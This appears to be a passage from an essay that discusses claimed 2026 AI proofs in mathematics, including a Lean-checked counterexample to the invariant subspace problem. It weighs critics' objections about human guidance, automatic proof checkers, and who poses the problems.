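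The other result is much shorter. An operator is a rule that moves every point of a space to another point, without bending straight lines and with the origin fixed. If a rule stretches a sheet of rubber sideways, each point on the horizontal line through the middle stays on that line. Such a line is an invariant subspace. In a space with finitely many dimensions, and with complex numbers as coordinates, every operator has at least one invariant line. The problem asks whether something similar holds in a Hilbert space with infinitely many dimensions, where we can still measure lengths and angles. Does every operator that stretches lengths by at most a fixed factor leave some smaller closed subspace in place, other than the origin alone? ("Closed" means that the subspace includes every point its own points get arbitrarily near.)

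Mathematicians had found counterexamples in more general spaces in the 1980s. For Hilbert spaces, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof in 2013 that the answer was yes, then withdrew it when someone found a gap. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, which proves that the answer is no. The contributions are described in Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on a Spanish mathematics blog:

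- **The network.** An internal research model found the proof on 14 November. Nine days earlier it had read a construction from an OpenAI result on an easier problem. OpenAI's construction keeps certain blocks of the operator apart, whereas Claude's links copies of the same block through small disturbances.
- **The proof checker.** Lean accepted a version of the proof with no gaps, and two outside checkers accepted the main theorems.
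- **People.** Anthropic's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and worked with Claude on the writing.

People also had to judge whether the Lean version matches the paper, because no machine checks that. Anthropic lists small differences, including an extra factor of two in one estimate. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the proof, which comes to 3,753 lines of Lean. Three checkers accepted it. The auditors also deleted the word "closed" from the theorem, which makes it false, and Lean rejected the altered proof. This test would have exposed a fault that the ordinary check might miss.

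### Whether the guidance was essential

Two days after the Riemann proof, Marcus wrote that AI could not have done it alone. He argued that Alpöge had driven the process with an expert's instincts, and that a general intelligence wouldn't have needed him.

Claude's failure in August is some evidence for this, because it had little human direction then and its approaches came nowhere near the hypothesis. The comparison is imperfect, since the models may have differed and OpenAI's October results gave the later attempt more to build on. Still, the simplest reading is that Alpöge's choice of direction mattered a lot.

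But Marcus's argument doesn't extend to difficult mathematics in general. The invariant subspace paper appeared ten days after his post, and the known human contribution was reading, checking and editing it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a *Quanta* report that similarly contrasts Alpöge's long collaboration with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

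Marcus also argues that the proof relied on Lean and Mathlib, which people built for mathematics and which have no equivalent in medicine or business. AlphaProof also depends on Lean. The fourth reading depends less on who wrote the checker than on whether a model could have written it. The logical core of HOL Light, an older proof checker, is about 400 lines long, and models write far longer programs. Mathlib is much bigger, but both proofs show that models can also put mathematics into Lean.

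The objection that most subjects can't have an automatic checker is harder to answer. Every tool-making success in this section had an automatic score. VentureBeat describes an 83-page paper on quantum gravity that a physicist wrote with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens, and that appeared five days after the Riemann proof. Volunteers had confirmed the Riemann proof within a day, but physicists were still arguing about the gravity paper, because no program can check whether a theory describes the world.

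Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which he sees as a special-purpose feat that didn't generalise. The comparison fits Lean better than it fits Claude, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude models also write software and speed up protein networks.

Marcus doesn't name a result that would change his mind, but his argument implies that he should reconsider if a model, without an expert steering it, made an advance of similar size in a field where results are slow and messy to check, such as a drug that works in trials. A model produced the invariant subspace proof without an expert steering it, but not in a field of that kind.

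### Who poses the problems

Roitblat made a broader objection before either proof existed. He lists 17 things that people contribute to current AI, including the training data, the network's design, the choice of problems and the prompt, and one that the machine contributes, which is adjusting its parameters by gradient descent. In his view, people turn a difficult problem into a well-structured one, with a clear test of success and a definite set of moves, and leave the machine the easy part.

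The list leaves out everything a model does after training. A trained model, not gradient descent, came up with the chain of theta lifts and linked the blocks of the operator. If we credit such ideas to gradient descent, we should also credit Alpöge's to evolution and his teachers.

Roitblat also argued that models can't solve new "insight problems", which become easy only when we see them differently. His example is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are cut off. Trying arrangements could take a very long time. But every domino covers one black and one red square, and the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the dominoes can't cover them all. Roitblat said that models can report insights like this when people have already published them but can't find new ones, and that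 they can't switch strategies unless a designer has built in both. The 2026 proofs are strong evidence against this. Even the failed attempt in August went through 650 ideas and made progress on a different question from the one people had asked.

Roitblat's point about structure is much stronger. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and the invariant subspace problem has had a precise form for decades. AlphaEvolve can't start until somebody writes a scoring program. By contrast, Roitblat asks whether the problem of climate change is to remove carbon from the air, emit less of it or protect cities such as Venice from floods. Anyone working on climate change has to decide what the problem is and what would count as progress.

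A general intelligence has to turn vague requests into definite tasks, as employees do every day, though it doesn't have to choose its own tasks. Models have some of this ability. Voyager chose its own tasks, GPT-6 Astra worked out the aims of games that came without instructions, and coding agents turn a one-line request into a plan. These problems are small compared with Roitblat's, and a developer had usually set up the environment so that a reasonable goal was easy to find.

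Roitblat would need to see a system start with a vague brief, such as reducing flood damage in a city, that nobody had clarified for it. The system would have to frame the problem, choose a measure of success and find a solution that works. A high test score wouldn't persuade him, because he argues that a correct answer doesn't show how a system found it, so he would also need a record of how the system reached its solution.

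### Whether the critics keep moving the standard

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks objections of this kind will never end. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, he describes a colleague who told him, less than a week after the Riemann proof, that AI can't be creative because no AI has posed a question as good as Riemann's. Häggström expects people to say one day that when AI enclosed the Sun in solar collectors, it was only a simple engineering project, and that AI hasn't yet colonised the Milky Way.

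He also points out that his colleague's test is almost impossible to pass now. An open problem takes years to become famous, as people try to solve it and fail, and AI has been able to do independent research in mathematics for less than a year. A question that a model posed last month could be excellent, but nobody would have had time to find out.

This is a good reply to the colleague, but it doesn't answer Roitblat, who said in advance that general intelligence includes specifying the problem. People may also have good reasons to change a standard. Many once thought that playing chess well required general intelligence. Deep Blue showed that it didn't, so it was right to drop chess as a test. But anyone who drops a test should name the next one before a machine passes it.

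Häggström's argument suggests a fair experiment, although he doesn't say what would count against his view. Mathematicians could collect questions posed by models and by people, remove the names, and record which ones lead to new work over the next ten years. If the models' questions led to almost no new work, the colleague would have been right about posing questions, and Häggström could no longer blame the lack of time.
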